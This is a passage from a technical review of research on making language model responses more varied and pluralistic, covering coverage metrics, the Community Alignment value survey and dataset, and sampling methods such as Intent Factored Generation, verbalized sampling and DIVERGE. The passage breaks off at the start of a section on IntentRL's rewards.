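A framework from August 2026 uses human responses to decide which kinds of variety count. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measure how much of what people write a model's responses come close to. They use three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten words that are as different as possible, and writing a Harry Potter story of 200 to 250 words. The method works as follows:

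1. Split the human responses at random into a reference half and a comparison half, and sample as many model responses as there are in one half.
2. Convert all the texts to embeddings, and find the distance from each reference text to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour among the other reference texts. The median of these distances is the radius, ε.
3. Count a reference text as covered if at least one model response lies within ε of it.

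If H is the set of reference texts, M the set of model responses and d the distance between two texts, then

$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{\bigl|\{h\in H:\min_{m\in M}d(h,m)\le\varepsilon\}\bigr|}{|H|}$$

Yang and colleagues repeat the last step with the comparison half to show how much an equally large sample of people would cover. They also calculate the *in-boundary rate*, the share of responses within ε of at least one reference text. Each half had 2,000 texts for the rope and story tasks and 500 for the word task. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows the averages at temperature 1.

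| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary rate, models | In-boundary rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 49.5% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Ten different words | 55.2% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Harry Potter stories | 53.4% | 88.5% | 95.9% | 89.9% |

The models' responses were at least as likely as other people's to resemble a text in the reference half, but they covered far fewer of its texts. At temperature 0.3, their coverage was 21%, 22% and 40%.

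Models did worst on unusual human responses. On the word task, the model with the highest coverage reached 75% of the human benchmark overall, but only 24% for the 30% of human responses furthest from the typical ones.

Combining models didn't raise coverage to the human benchmark. Yang and colleagues mixed responses from all five models at both temperatures, keeping the total number the same. The mixture covered one percentage point more than the best single model on the word task and less on the other two tasks. Even with ten times as many responses as the human sample, it reached only 79% to 89% of the human benchmark. A developer who builds a larger pool by sampling from several models may therefore still miss many of the same intents.

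The five models are small and dated, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The story comparison also has a flaw that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The models wrote complete stories for a prompt, while the human texts came from a fan fiction website where people write for their own community. This difference may explain part of the gap.

Embedding distance is also a less reliable guide to similarity for stories than for short answers. Yang and colleagues had two people and two language models judge 600 pairs of nearby texts. For the rope task, the judges called 77% of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23% of the pairs too far apart to count as covered. For the events in the stories, the figures were 32% and 11%. A story can therefore count as covered even when the nearest model story has a different plot.

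This measure would handle F correctly in the Mercury example. Suppose 100 people each write the answer they would like to receive, 50 about the planet, 30 about the metal and 20 about the god. Suppose also that each of the responses A to D is close to every human text that uses the same meaning of "Mercury". Then {A, C, D} covers all 100 texts, while {A, B, C} and {A, C, F} each cover 80. F adds nothing because it isn't close to any of the texts. The score also accounts for intent shares without a separate estimate, because each person contributes one text.

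Collecting the texts would be harder than for the rope task. People who ask about Mercury usually can't write the answer they need, and what people write may differ from what they want to read. A researcher could instead ask each person to describe the answer they wanted, and have judges decide which model responses match the description. The judges could also reject a careless response on the right subject, which embedding distance alone might count as covering the intent.

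## Community Alignment, which samples responses for people with different values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss." One wants comfort that draws on their faith, and the other wants comfort without religion. Both mean the same thing, so listing possible meanings of the message wouldn't show how their preferences differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed which responses people prefer, compared the results with what 21 language models write, and released a dataset called *Community Alignment* for training models on a wider range of preferences.

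### The five-country survey

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's adult population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Each participant saw 20 of them and chose one of four short responses to each.

One of the four responses was the default from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For the other three, the researchers told the same model to vary its answer along a dimension of values, then picked one from each end and one balanced response.

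For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international poll. The first runs from an emphasis on religion, family ties and authority (*traditional* values) to an emphasis on reason and individual choice (*secular-rational* values). The second runs from a priority on economic and physical security (*survival* values) to a priority on autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions (*self-expression* values). In a smaller study with about 200 people per country, these two had separated people's preferences better than the other two dimensions tested.

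Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a dimension was their average score. To place the models on the same scale, the researchers had each model answer the prompts freely 20 times. GPT-4o then judged which side of the balanced response each answer fell on.

In every country, people's scores spread widely around the balanced midpoint, and the countries differed little. Nearly all the models' English scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They leaned this way less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, when introducing a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saved time in Hindi.

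### What the 41% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both dimensions, so the figure is the share of people whose choices lean the same way as the models' responses. The other 59% wouldn't necessarily dislike those responses.

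Americans chose the default response 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The main analysis excludes these choices because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. This is a good reason not to treat the choices as evidence about values, but they do show that one default response can please many people.

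Leaving them out also means that each person's score is based on few choices. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so if these were evenly divided, about three choices per dimension remained. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would average 0.5 or more on one dimension 63% of the time, and on both about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, a figure of about 41% could therefore arise even if nobody had stable preferences. This affects the estimate of how much people really disagree, but not the finding that the models lean one way. Splitting each person's choices in half and checking whether the halves agree would help to measure the real disagreement.

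### Why training can't learn a preference that no response expresses

When developers collect preferences for training, people usually choose among four responses at most. If all four responses to the grieving user are secular, a religious person can only choose the best secular one. The dataset then records a preference for that response and nothing about religion.

The formula that many training methods use makes this precise. As Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) set out in *MixDPO*, the chance that someone prefers response y to response z depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(y) − r(z). Suppose the reward has two parts, general quality q and religious content v, with weights a and b. The difference is then

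$$r(y)-r(z)=a\,[q(y)-q(z)]+b\,[v(y)-v(z)]$$

If every candidate is equally secular, the last bracket is always zero. Any value of b fits the data equally well, so more annotators or a better training method can't reveal how much religious content people want.

Independent samples often miss some values. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four responses included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random words don't necessarily express different values.

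### Negatively correlated sampling

The remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues do this with a single prompt: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model writes all four together, so it can make each differ from the ones before it. The prompt doesn't name any values, so the model chooses what to vary.

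With this prompt, average coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would need at least 23 responses to reach the same coverage of traditional values and at least 9 for survival values. It would need more if some prompts almost never produce responses with these values.

Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, may explain part of the increase. It correctly placed 80% to 84% of the responses written for the survey on the traditional dimension, depending on the language. If it wrongly called a fifth of secular responses traditional, 59% of all-secular sets would appear to contain a traditional response. The figure for independent samples was only 15%, so it made this error much less often on ordinary responses. But negatively correlated responses may lie closer to the balanced response, where errors are more likely.

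The paper's examples show that negatively correlated sampling produces varied responses for at least some prompts. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's independent responses began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the negatively correlated set, one response suggested talking through the task, another suggested spending five minutes on it, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

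### Results for four training methods

To test whether better candidates help training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations with 1,500 people. They compared PRISM's original responses, drawn independently from 21 models, with negatively correlated responses from Llama 3.3 70B alone. For each of the four values, a GPT-4o judge picked the response that expressed it most. The researchers then tried four methods:

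- *Prompt steering* puts ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.
- *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses.
- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.
- *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) has the model write new responses and reinforces those that the judge favours.

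The table shows how often the judge found that the adapted Llama 3.3 70B expressed the target value more than the original model did. A result of 50% means no change. The first number in each cell is for PRISM's original responses and the second for negatively correlated ones.

| Method | Traditional | Secular-rational | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 52% → 59% | 50% → 56% | 52% → 53% | 56% → 86% |
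| SFT | 54% → 71% | 51% → 55% | 60% → 78% | 54% → 70% |
| SFT, then DPO | 53% → 82% | 52% → 64% | 60% → 85% | 62% → 87% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 59% → 79% | 50% → 55% | 60% → 88% | 50% → 64% |

Varied candidate responses improved training even towards values that the models already favoured, because a method can't learn to prefer secular responses without less secular ones to compare them with. Negatively correlated responses did better in 31 of 32 comparisons, including those on a smaller Llama model. The exception was prompt steering towards survival values on the smaller model, which fell from 49% to 43%.

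The same judge chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models. This suits a test of whether training can learn a given preference, since the methods failed to learn even the judge's own preferences from the original responses. But it doesn't show that religious people would like the models trained towards traditional values, because the judge could prefer a caricature of a traditional response or an unhelpful one. When the limit on how far GRPO could move a model from the original was too loose, some models trained on PRISM's responses answered "no" to almost everything.

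### The released dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. In later turns, all four responses were negatively correlated. Keeping the default in the first turn is sensible, given how often people chose it in the survey. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

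At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same responses divide. This is useful for estimating intent shares, but a sample of ten can miss a minority. A group that makes up 10% of users would be absent from 35% of random samples of that size. The choices also don't show which other responses people would have accepted. If six people choose a secular response and four a religious one, the four might have found the secular response acceptable or useless. Coverage depends on which is true, so a dataset for evaluating response sets would also have to record which responses each person would accept.

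The annotators don't fully represent their countries. They all needed some English, and 77% of the Americans had completed post-secondary education. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education. Imai and colleagues trained a small model with DPO on Community Alignment and on PRISM. In both cases, it tended to fit the choices of the less represented education groups worse than average. Including a group in the data therefore doesn't ensure that a model learns that group's preferences as well as others'.

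### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect different values:

- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if it has some evidence behind it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully expressing a particular perspective on request.
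- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model covers expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable model told to put people with limited mobility first does so in its answer. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the positions in those proportions.

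A response set mainly serves Overton pluralism, which Sorensen and colleagues define for both sets and single responses. Their definition requires every reasonable answer, which four responses often can't provide, so coverage is a more practical goal. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a model to put several perspectives in one answer. This works well for a policy question, where a reader may want to compare positions, but less well for grief, where a message that offers both prayer and a secular alternative may comfort neither a religious reader nor a secular one.

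Distributional pluralism can serve individual users badly. Suppose the residents in the street example each want the answer they agree with. A single answer drawn in proportion to opinion suits a random resident 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), while the most popular answer suits one 50% of the time. Independent draws also often miss a position, as they do with the meanings of Mercury. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey, but a good response set has to include minority answers more reliably than independent draws do.

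With steerable pluralism, a developer could build a set of responses by asking the model for one perspective at a time. After the user chooses a response, the model could keep to that perspective for the rest of the conversation.

These goals need separate tests. Wu and Bodhwani classified research by its goal and by whose preferences it used as a standard. Only four of their 38 classifications concern Overton pluralism, the kind of pluralism closest to response sets. They also show that a model can match overall preferences while misrepresenting each group. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an answer, a model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50%.

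### Value dimensions compared with search intents

Values are a matter of degree, unlike the meanings of "Mercury". Suppose 30% of users want a traditional response, 40% a balanced one and 30% a secular one. Score a user's satisfaction as 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a response half the scale away, and 0 for the opposite end. The best single response is the balanced one, which averages 0.70, compared with 0.50 for either end. With two responses, the balanced one plus either end averages 0.85, while the two ends together average 0.80, so a method that chose the two most different responses would pick a worse pair. These figures assume that people partly accept a compromise. If they reject anything short of an exact match, the three preferences are like the separate meanings of an ambiguous request.

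Each person also has a position on both dimensions at once, but the coverage figures count each value separately. A set can therefore include a traditional response and a survival response but nothing for a user who wants both in the same answer. In the survey, each prompt's set varied along only one dimension, so the choices don't directly show how people would trade off the two dimensions.

TREC's organisers drew their intents from search logs, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from existing theories of values. The two main dimensions came from questions about topics like God, abortion and national pride, which have little to do with someone's wish to stop procrastinating. Each dimension also combines attitudes that need not go together. For example, the judge's instructions link survival values with both economic security and low tolerance, so the same label could apply to careful advice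 about money and to suspicion of foreigners.

The finding that independent samples are too similar depends less on the choice of dimensions, because samples that miss even these broad differences probably miss subtler ones too. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the remedy is narrower, since they measured its benefit only on these two dimensions.

### When asking for diverse values fails

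A model asked for diverse values may produce stereotypes, and the wording of the prompt makes a difference. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes prompts that name a perspective, such as "Answer as someone who votes for the Republican party". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models asked to describe themselves as members of a social group used fewer stereotypes when the prompt suggested the group through a name, or used an interview format, than when it stated the group directly.

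Negatively correlated sampling doesn't name a group, but the model can still invent one. In an early test, one of Llama's responses to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity". For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore told the model not to use such openings. The advice itself may still be a stereotype, and people who hold those values would have to judge whether it is.

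Models may also avoid taking sides. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) assigned three models agreeing, disagreeing and diplomatic stances. On sensitive prompts, the responses sometimes became similarly hedged whatever the stance. The 60 prompts in the five-country survey were mostly uncontroversial, so coverage could be lower for the requests people disagree about most.

Further training could make the problem worse. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, describe how reward training can turn a small majority into near-uniformity. If π₀ is the original model, r the reward and η the strength of training, the ideal trained model is

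$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,r(x,y)}$$

Suppose 55% of people prefer one of two responses, and the original model writes both equally often. Under the usual choice formula, their rewards differ by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model then gives the majority's response 88% of the time at η = 10 and 98% of the time at η = 20.

Dierking and colleagues then trained three models towards one side of six cultural differences, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models increasingly favoured that side by default and became worse at taking the other side when told to. They failed mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested side. Refusals explained only a small share of the failures. Training the models only to recognise the matching answers restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the new default.

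This training was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers usually train for a mixture of goals. Still, negatively correlated sampling depends on the model's ability to express values it doesn't favour, so developers should retest that ability after further training.

### Personalisation as an alternative to a set

If a model knew what each user wanted, it could write one suitable response, and nobody would have to read four. A user who has asked for religious advice before would be better off with a single religious response than with a negatively correlated set, since 40% of such sets contained nothing traditional. But the model needs reliable information about the user, and nationality is a poor guide because preferences in the five-country survey varied much more within countries than between them.

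Learning from a person's earlier choices is also difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the best current reward models struggle to judge responses by individual preferences. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that methods for predicting individual judgments worked better for people who agreed more with others. More training data from a person was not significantly linked to better predictions. Personalisation may therefore work worst for people with unusual preferences, who also have the most to gain from it. High average accuracy could hide this, much as average satisfaction hides the users VRisk is designed to find.

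Showing a set of responses doesn't require predicting what an individual wants, and it lets people choose differently on different occasions. A religious person may want a prayer when grieving but a secular toast for a colleague's wedding. Users have more to read, which is easier to justify for advice than for a routine email. A developer could show a set when a request depends on values and the user's preference is unknown, then continue in the style of the response the user chooses. Those choices could also help with later personalisation, but only if the sets are varied enough to include what the person wants.

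## Intent Factored Generation and other ways to sample different responses

The simplest way to get several responses from a model is to send it the same prompt several times. Suppose a model answers "Tell me about Mercury" with the planet 96% of the time, the metal 3% and the god 1%. If a meaning has probability p, n independent draws include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Four draws include the metal 11% of the time and the god 4%, and about one set of four draws in 290 includes all three meanings. It would take 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including the god.

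The odds improve if the model writes about each meaning as often as users want it, but four sampled responses still often miss a meaning. With the true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, they include the metal 76% of the time, the god 59%, and all three meanings 36%. The random-string prompt from Misaki and Akiba can bring a model closer to such shares. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 to pick among three options with unequal stated probabilities, the prompt reduced the mismatch between those probabilities and the model's picks by 91% on a standard measure. But a developer who knows the meanings and their shares can just request one response about each meaning.

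*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures repetition by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent draws are the same. If two responses count as the same when they address the same meaning, this chance is 92% for the skewed model and 38% for the true shares. Four responses that cover all three meanings repeat less, because only one of their six pairs (17%) matches.

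### Why temperature changes wording more than meaning

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities at every token, but only a few tokens determine which meaning a response addresses. For example, after "Mercury is the", the word "smallest" probably leads to the planet and "only" to the metal that is liquid at room temperature. The hundreds of tokens that follow mostly determine the wording.

If a temperature of 2 acted directly on the meanings, it would change their probabilities from 96%, 3% and 1% to 78%, 14% and 8%. Four draws would then include the metal 45% of the time and the god 28%. But the temperature also acts on every other token, so the text becomes incoherent before the meanings become evenly balanced. Suppose words that don't fit have a combined probability of 0.1% at each token, and the higher temperature raises this to 1%. The chance that a 300-token response contains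 no such word then falls from 74% to 5%.

Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that responses to open-ended prompts stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and it chose the first in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the most probable option was over a million times as probable as the next. Producing a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a temperature of about 17, but the model's interface allows at most 2.

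Training models to follow instructions seems to widen these gaps. Jang and colleagues measured the *total variation distance* between the requested and actual probabilities, which is the share of probability in the wrong place. For the open model OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 before this training and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over its three stages.

### Choosing an intent before writing

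*Intent Factored Generation* (Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate temperature for the choice of content. In this method (IFG), the model first writes a short statement of what the response will contain, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature. It then writes the response at a lower temperature, with the prompt and the statement in its context. For a question about Mercury, the first step might produce only "planet", "metal" or "god". A temperature of 2 in this step would change how often each meaning comes up without disrupting the sentences that follow.

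Ahmed and colleagues explain the choice of temperatures using *entropy*, written H, which measures how unpredictable something is. For an intent i and a response r,

$$H(r)=H(i)+H(r\mid i)-H(i\mid r)$$

The first term, H(i), is the variety of the intents, and the second, H(r | i), is the variety among responses to the same intent. The last, H(i | r), is the uncertainty about the intent that remains after reading the response. A higher temperature in the first step increases H(i). A higher temperature in the second step increases H(r | i), but it can also make the response drift from its intent, which increases H(i | r) and cancels some of the gain.

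Developers can use IFG by putting examples of the format in the prompt or by training a model on responses that another model has labelled with intents. Ahmed and colleagues tested the first approach on 182 programming problems, with intents written as comments in the code. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with *min-p*, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. The table shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

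| Method | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFG | 16.5% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 18.7% | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Min-p | 18.7% | 25.8% | 28.0% |

This is the same measure as Chen and Karger's 1-call at n, with a correct program in place of a relevant page. Each IFG attempt was slightly less likely to be correct than an ordinary sample, but with ten attempts per problem, IFG solved 55 problems and ordinary sampling solved 48.

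In mathematics, the model stated an intent before each step, such as "Rewrite in terms of sin and cos". Short summaries like this raised single-attempt accuracy from 60.0% to 70.5%, while one-word intents lowered it to 35.3% and wordy ones to 50.1%. IFG did just as well when the intent and the step that followed were sampled at the same temperature, so the benefit came from stating a plan rather than from varying the plans.

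The separate temperatures did help with conversation and with comments on news articles. In both tests, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model group responses that meant the same thing, and measured variety by the entropy over the groups. At the same level of variety, a chatbot trained with IFG scored higher with a reward model than an ordinary chatbot. Its responses were also more coherent, but they scored worse on five measures of toxicity. A model trained on 556,000 Reddit comments wrote more coherent comments with IFG than with ordinary sampling when both methods produced highly varied comments.

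### The model's plans and the user's intents

IFG resembles explicit methods such as IA-Select and xQuAD because it names an intent before producing a response to serve it. But an "intent" in IFG is the model's plan for a response, which users may not want. Ten plans for Mercury could include the planet's orbit, its craters and a bedtime story about it, but omit the metal. Another plan could be about Mercury outboard motors. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether a set of responses served users who wanted different things.

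IFG also draws each plan independently of the meanings that earlier responses covered. Even with probabilities of 78%, 14% and 8%, four draws include all three meanings only 10% of the time. A developer could improve on this by drawing many plans before generating any responses. At those probabilities, 100 one-word plans would almost certainly include both the metal and the god, and would take fewer tokens than a single long response. The developer could then merge duplicates, remove plans that nobody is likely to want, and generate one response for each of the rest. Ahmed and colleagues suggest filtering plans for safety in a similar way, but didn't test it.

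### Independent, listed and sequential responses

A model can also avoid repetition by seeing its earlier responses. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting several solutions to a school mathematics problem: sampling them independently, asking for several in one list, and asking for one after another with the earlier ones in the prompt. Negatively correlated sampling, used for Community Alignment, is a version of the list method. All three methods need only a prompt, whereas multi-answer reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the whole set of answers.

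The table shows three of the five Qwen3 models tested. The last column gives the share of arithmetic steps in each set that were distinct.

| Model | Method | Usable solutions | Accuracy | Distinct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Independent | 4.2 | 91% | 35% |
| | List | 2.8 | 90% | 64% |
| | One after another | 4.9 | 91% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | Independent | 4.9 | 94% | 32% |
| | List | 3.6 | 92% | 57% |
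| | One after another | 5.0 | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Independent | 4.7 | 89% | 31% |
| | List | 2.3 | 73% | 65% |
| | One after another | 4.2 | 87% | 62% |

Both alternatives to independent sampling produced more varied solutions for every model. Troshin and colleagues describe the quality as comparable, which is true for most models, but accuracy fell sharply in two cases. They attribute part of the loss to answers their software failed to read.

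The figures for lists probably overstate the variety. The list prompt didn't specify a number of solutions, so the lists were shorter, and short sets contain less repetition. Three identical solutions would score 33%, while five would score 20%. Length doesn't explain the results for sequential requests, which produced about as many solutions as independent sampling did. The temperature of 0.6 may also have made the independent samples unusually similar. The test concerns different routes to one correct answer, so it doesn't measure how well the methods cover different meanings.

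The methods also differ in how much time and computation they take. Suppose a user wants five responses of 500 tokens each. With enough hardware, a model can write five independent responses in about the time it takes to write one. A list takes about five times as long, but a model that reasons before answering reasons only once. Sequential requests need five separate calls, and the model has to process a total of 5,000 tokens of earlier responses. However, they suit a user who presses a button to try again, because the system writes another response only when the user wants one.

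### Verbalized sampling

*Verbalized sampling* prompts a model for a list of responses with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt for five responses drawn at random, either from all the possibilities or only from those with a probability below 0.10. Lowering this limit makes the responses more varied.

Zhang and colleagues blame some of the repetition in ordinary responses on the people who rate responses for training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, where "typical" means more probable under a model without instruction training. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of winning by 42% to 47%. If this preference has weight α in the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model π₀, then among equally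 good responses the trained model satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If each meaning of Mercury had a single response and γ were 6, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would become 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The size of γ in real models is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole response.

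They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, generating 30 responses to each prompt. The first number in each cell of the table is the average difference in meaning between responses, measured with embeddings, and the second is a quality score from another language model. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Task and model | Independent | One after another | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
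| Poems, GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 68.6 | 11.8 / 67.2 | 10.6 / 65.6 | 15.2 / 63.7 |
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 / 65.6 | 23.2 / 69.2 | 22.2 / 66.4 | 28.2 / 65.0 |
| Poems, o3 | 13.2 / 77.0 | 14.0 / 78.4 | 26.8 / 76.9 | 26.0 / 77.0 |
| Jokes, GPT-4.1 | 27.0 / 84.3 | 56.6 / 83.9 | 58.0 / 83.3 | 60.2 / 83.4 |
| Jokes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 17.4 / 84.4 | 52.0 / 86.1 | 51.2 / 88.0 | 60.2 / 84.6 |

For jokes, most of the gain in variety comes from asking for a list, and adding probabilities adds little. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of independent samples 1.83, lists 2.93 and lists with probabilities 3.01. Probabilities made a larger difference for poems, where the corresponding ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

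Other tests found smaller benefits or lower quality. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o had to name as many correct answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, an ordinary list covered 92.8% of them and a list with probabilities 87.2%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling lowered judged quality from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues had found that larger models gained more variety and lost less quality, but GPT-5.4's quality still dropped noticeably. Lists can also shorten the responses. When *Gacha Decoding* (2026) used the method for stories without specifying a length, the stories were one sentence long.

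### DIVERGE and retrieved pages

A model that searches the web could find varied material instead of relying on its own habits. However, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, show that varied pages don't necessarily lead to varied answers, because the model tends to pick out the same points each time. Their system, DIVERGE, therefore chooses a new viewpoint before each search:

1. It answers the question once from retrieved pages and summarises the viewpoint of that answer.
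2. It compares the viewpoints so far and names one they haven't covered.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint and ranks the results with an extended form of maximal marginal relevance (MMR). The ranking penalises similarity to pages from earlier rounds as well as to pages already picked in the current one.
4. It writes an answer from the new pages, revises it to fit the original question, and returns to step 2.

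Hu and colleagues took 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections and generated ten answers per question. A language model rated the answers' quality, including relevance and factual accuracy. To measure variety, they split the answers into separate claims and calculated the share that didn't overlap. The table shows a combined score for quality and variety, from 0 to 1, for one of the collections, Infinity-Chat.

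| Method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.417 | 0.346 |
| List | 0.160 | 0.518 |
| One after another | 0.556 | 0.450 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.273 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.319 | 0.329 |
| Retrieval with MMR | 0.330 | 0.334 |
| DIVERGE | 0.728 | 0.713 |

Using MMR to choose the pages made almost no difference. DIVERGE produced roughly twice as much variety as independent sampling, while quality fell by less than 2% on average. Lists and verbalized sampling did worse than independent sampling with GPT-5-mini but better with GPT-5.1, so a developer would need to test them on their own model. The list prompt asked for bullet points, which may have lowered its quality scores.

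DIVERGE is closer to explicit diversification than IFG is, because it keeps a record of the viewpoints it has covered. But it looks for new viewpoints without estimating how many people want them. Hu and colleagues examined 30 of its low-quality answers and found that 40% partly strayed from what the user wanted and 17% overemphasised side issues. Each answer also needs a search and several model calls, and each round has to wait for the previous one.

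### Stated probabilities and intent shares

IA-Select could use the probabilities from verbalized sampling directly if they matched intent shares. Zhang and colleagues give some evidence that these probabilities reflect how often things appear in text. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. But frequency in text can differ from intent shares, because people don't always want what writers mention most.

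The probabilities are also assigned to responses rather than intents, so if a list contains one response about Mercury's orbit and another about its craters, the planet's probability is split between them. Prompting only for responses with a probability below 0.10 deliberately leaves out the most typical ones. Users of the method often ignore the numbers, and *Gacha Decoding* discards them after separating the responses.

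A developer could instead ask the model what share of people have each intent. In the closest test, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how Americans answered 100 survey questions. Its estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when the model answered as 100 simulated people. Stated shares were therefore much more accurate than shares counted from samples. Even on the 25 questions where the estimates were worst, they were closer to the real results than the simulated answers (0.34 against 0.49). However, these questions came with fixed answer options, and a model asked about Mercury would first have to think of the possible meanings.

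An error of 0.22 can change which responses a system shows. With an error that size, a system could estimate the shares for Mercury as 72% for the planet, 28% for the metal and nothing for the god. The set with the best estimated coverage would then be {A, B, C}, which satisfies only 69% of users if B repeats A. An exhaustive search that assumed equal shares would still choose {A, C, D}, which satisfies 85%. When shares are uncertain, a developer can reduce this risk by giving every plausible intent a minimum share.

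## IntentRL, which lists interpretations with their answers

A single response can also serve people who mean different things by the same request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, by Saparina and Lapata, presents IntentRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. A reader can look for the interpretation they meant and skip the others.

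One of their examples is a request to a film database: "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. In SQL, the language in which programs query databases, the two readings differ by one pair of brackets:

| Interpretation | Condition in the query |
|---|---|
| The budget applies to both genres | (genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20 |
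| The budget applies only to thrillers | genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20 |

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the second query returns every horror film, whatever it cost. Suppose the database contains two horror films, which cost 5 million and 20 million, and a thriller that cost 20 million. The first query returns two films and the second returns all three. A user who sees only one of these results may not notice that it answers the wrong question.

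### The two rewards

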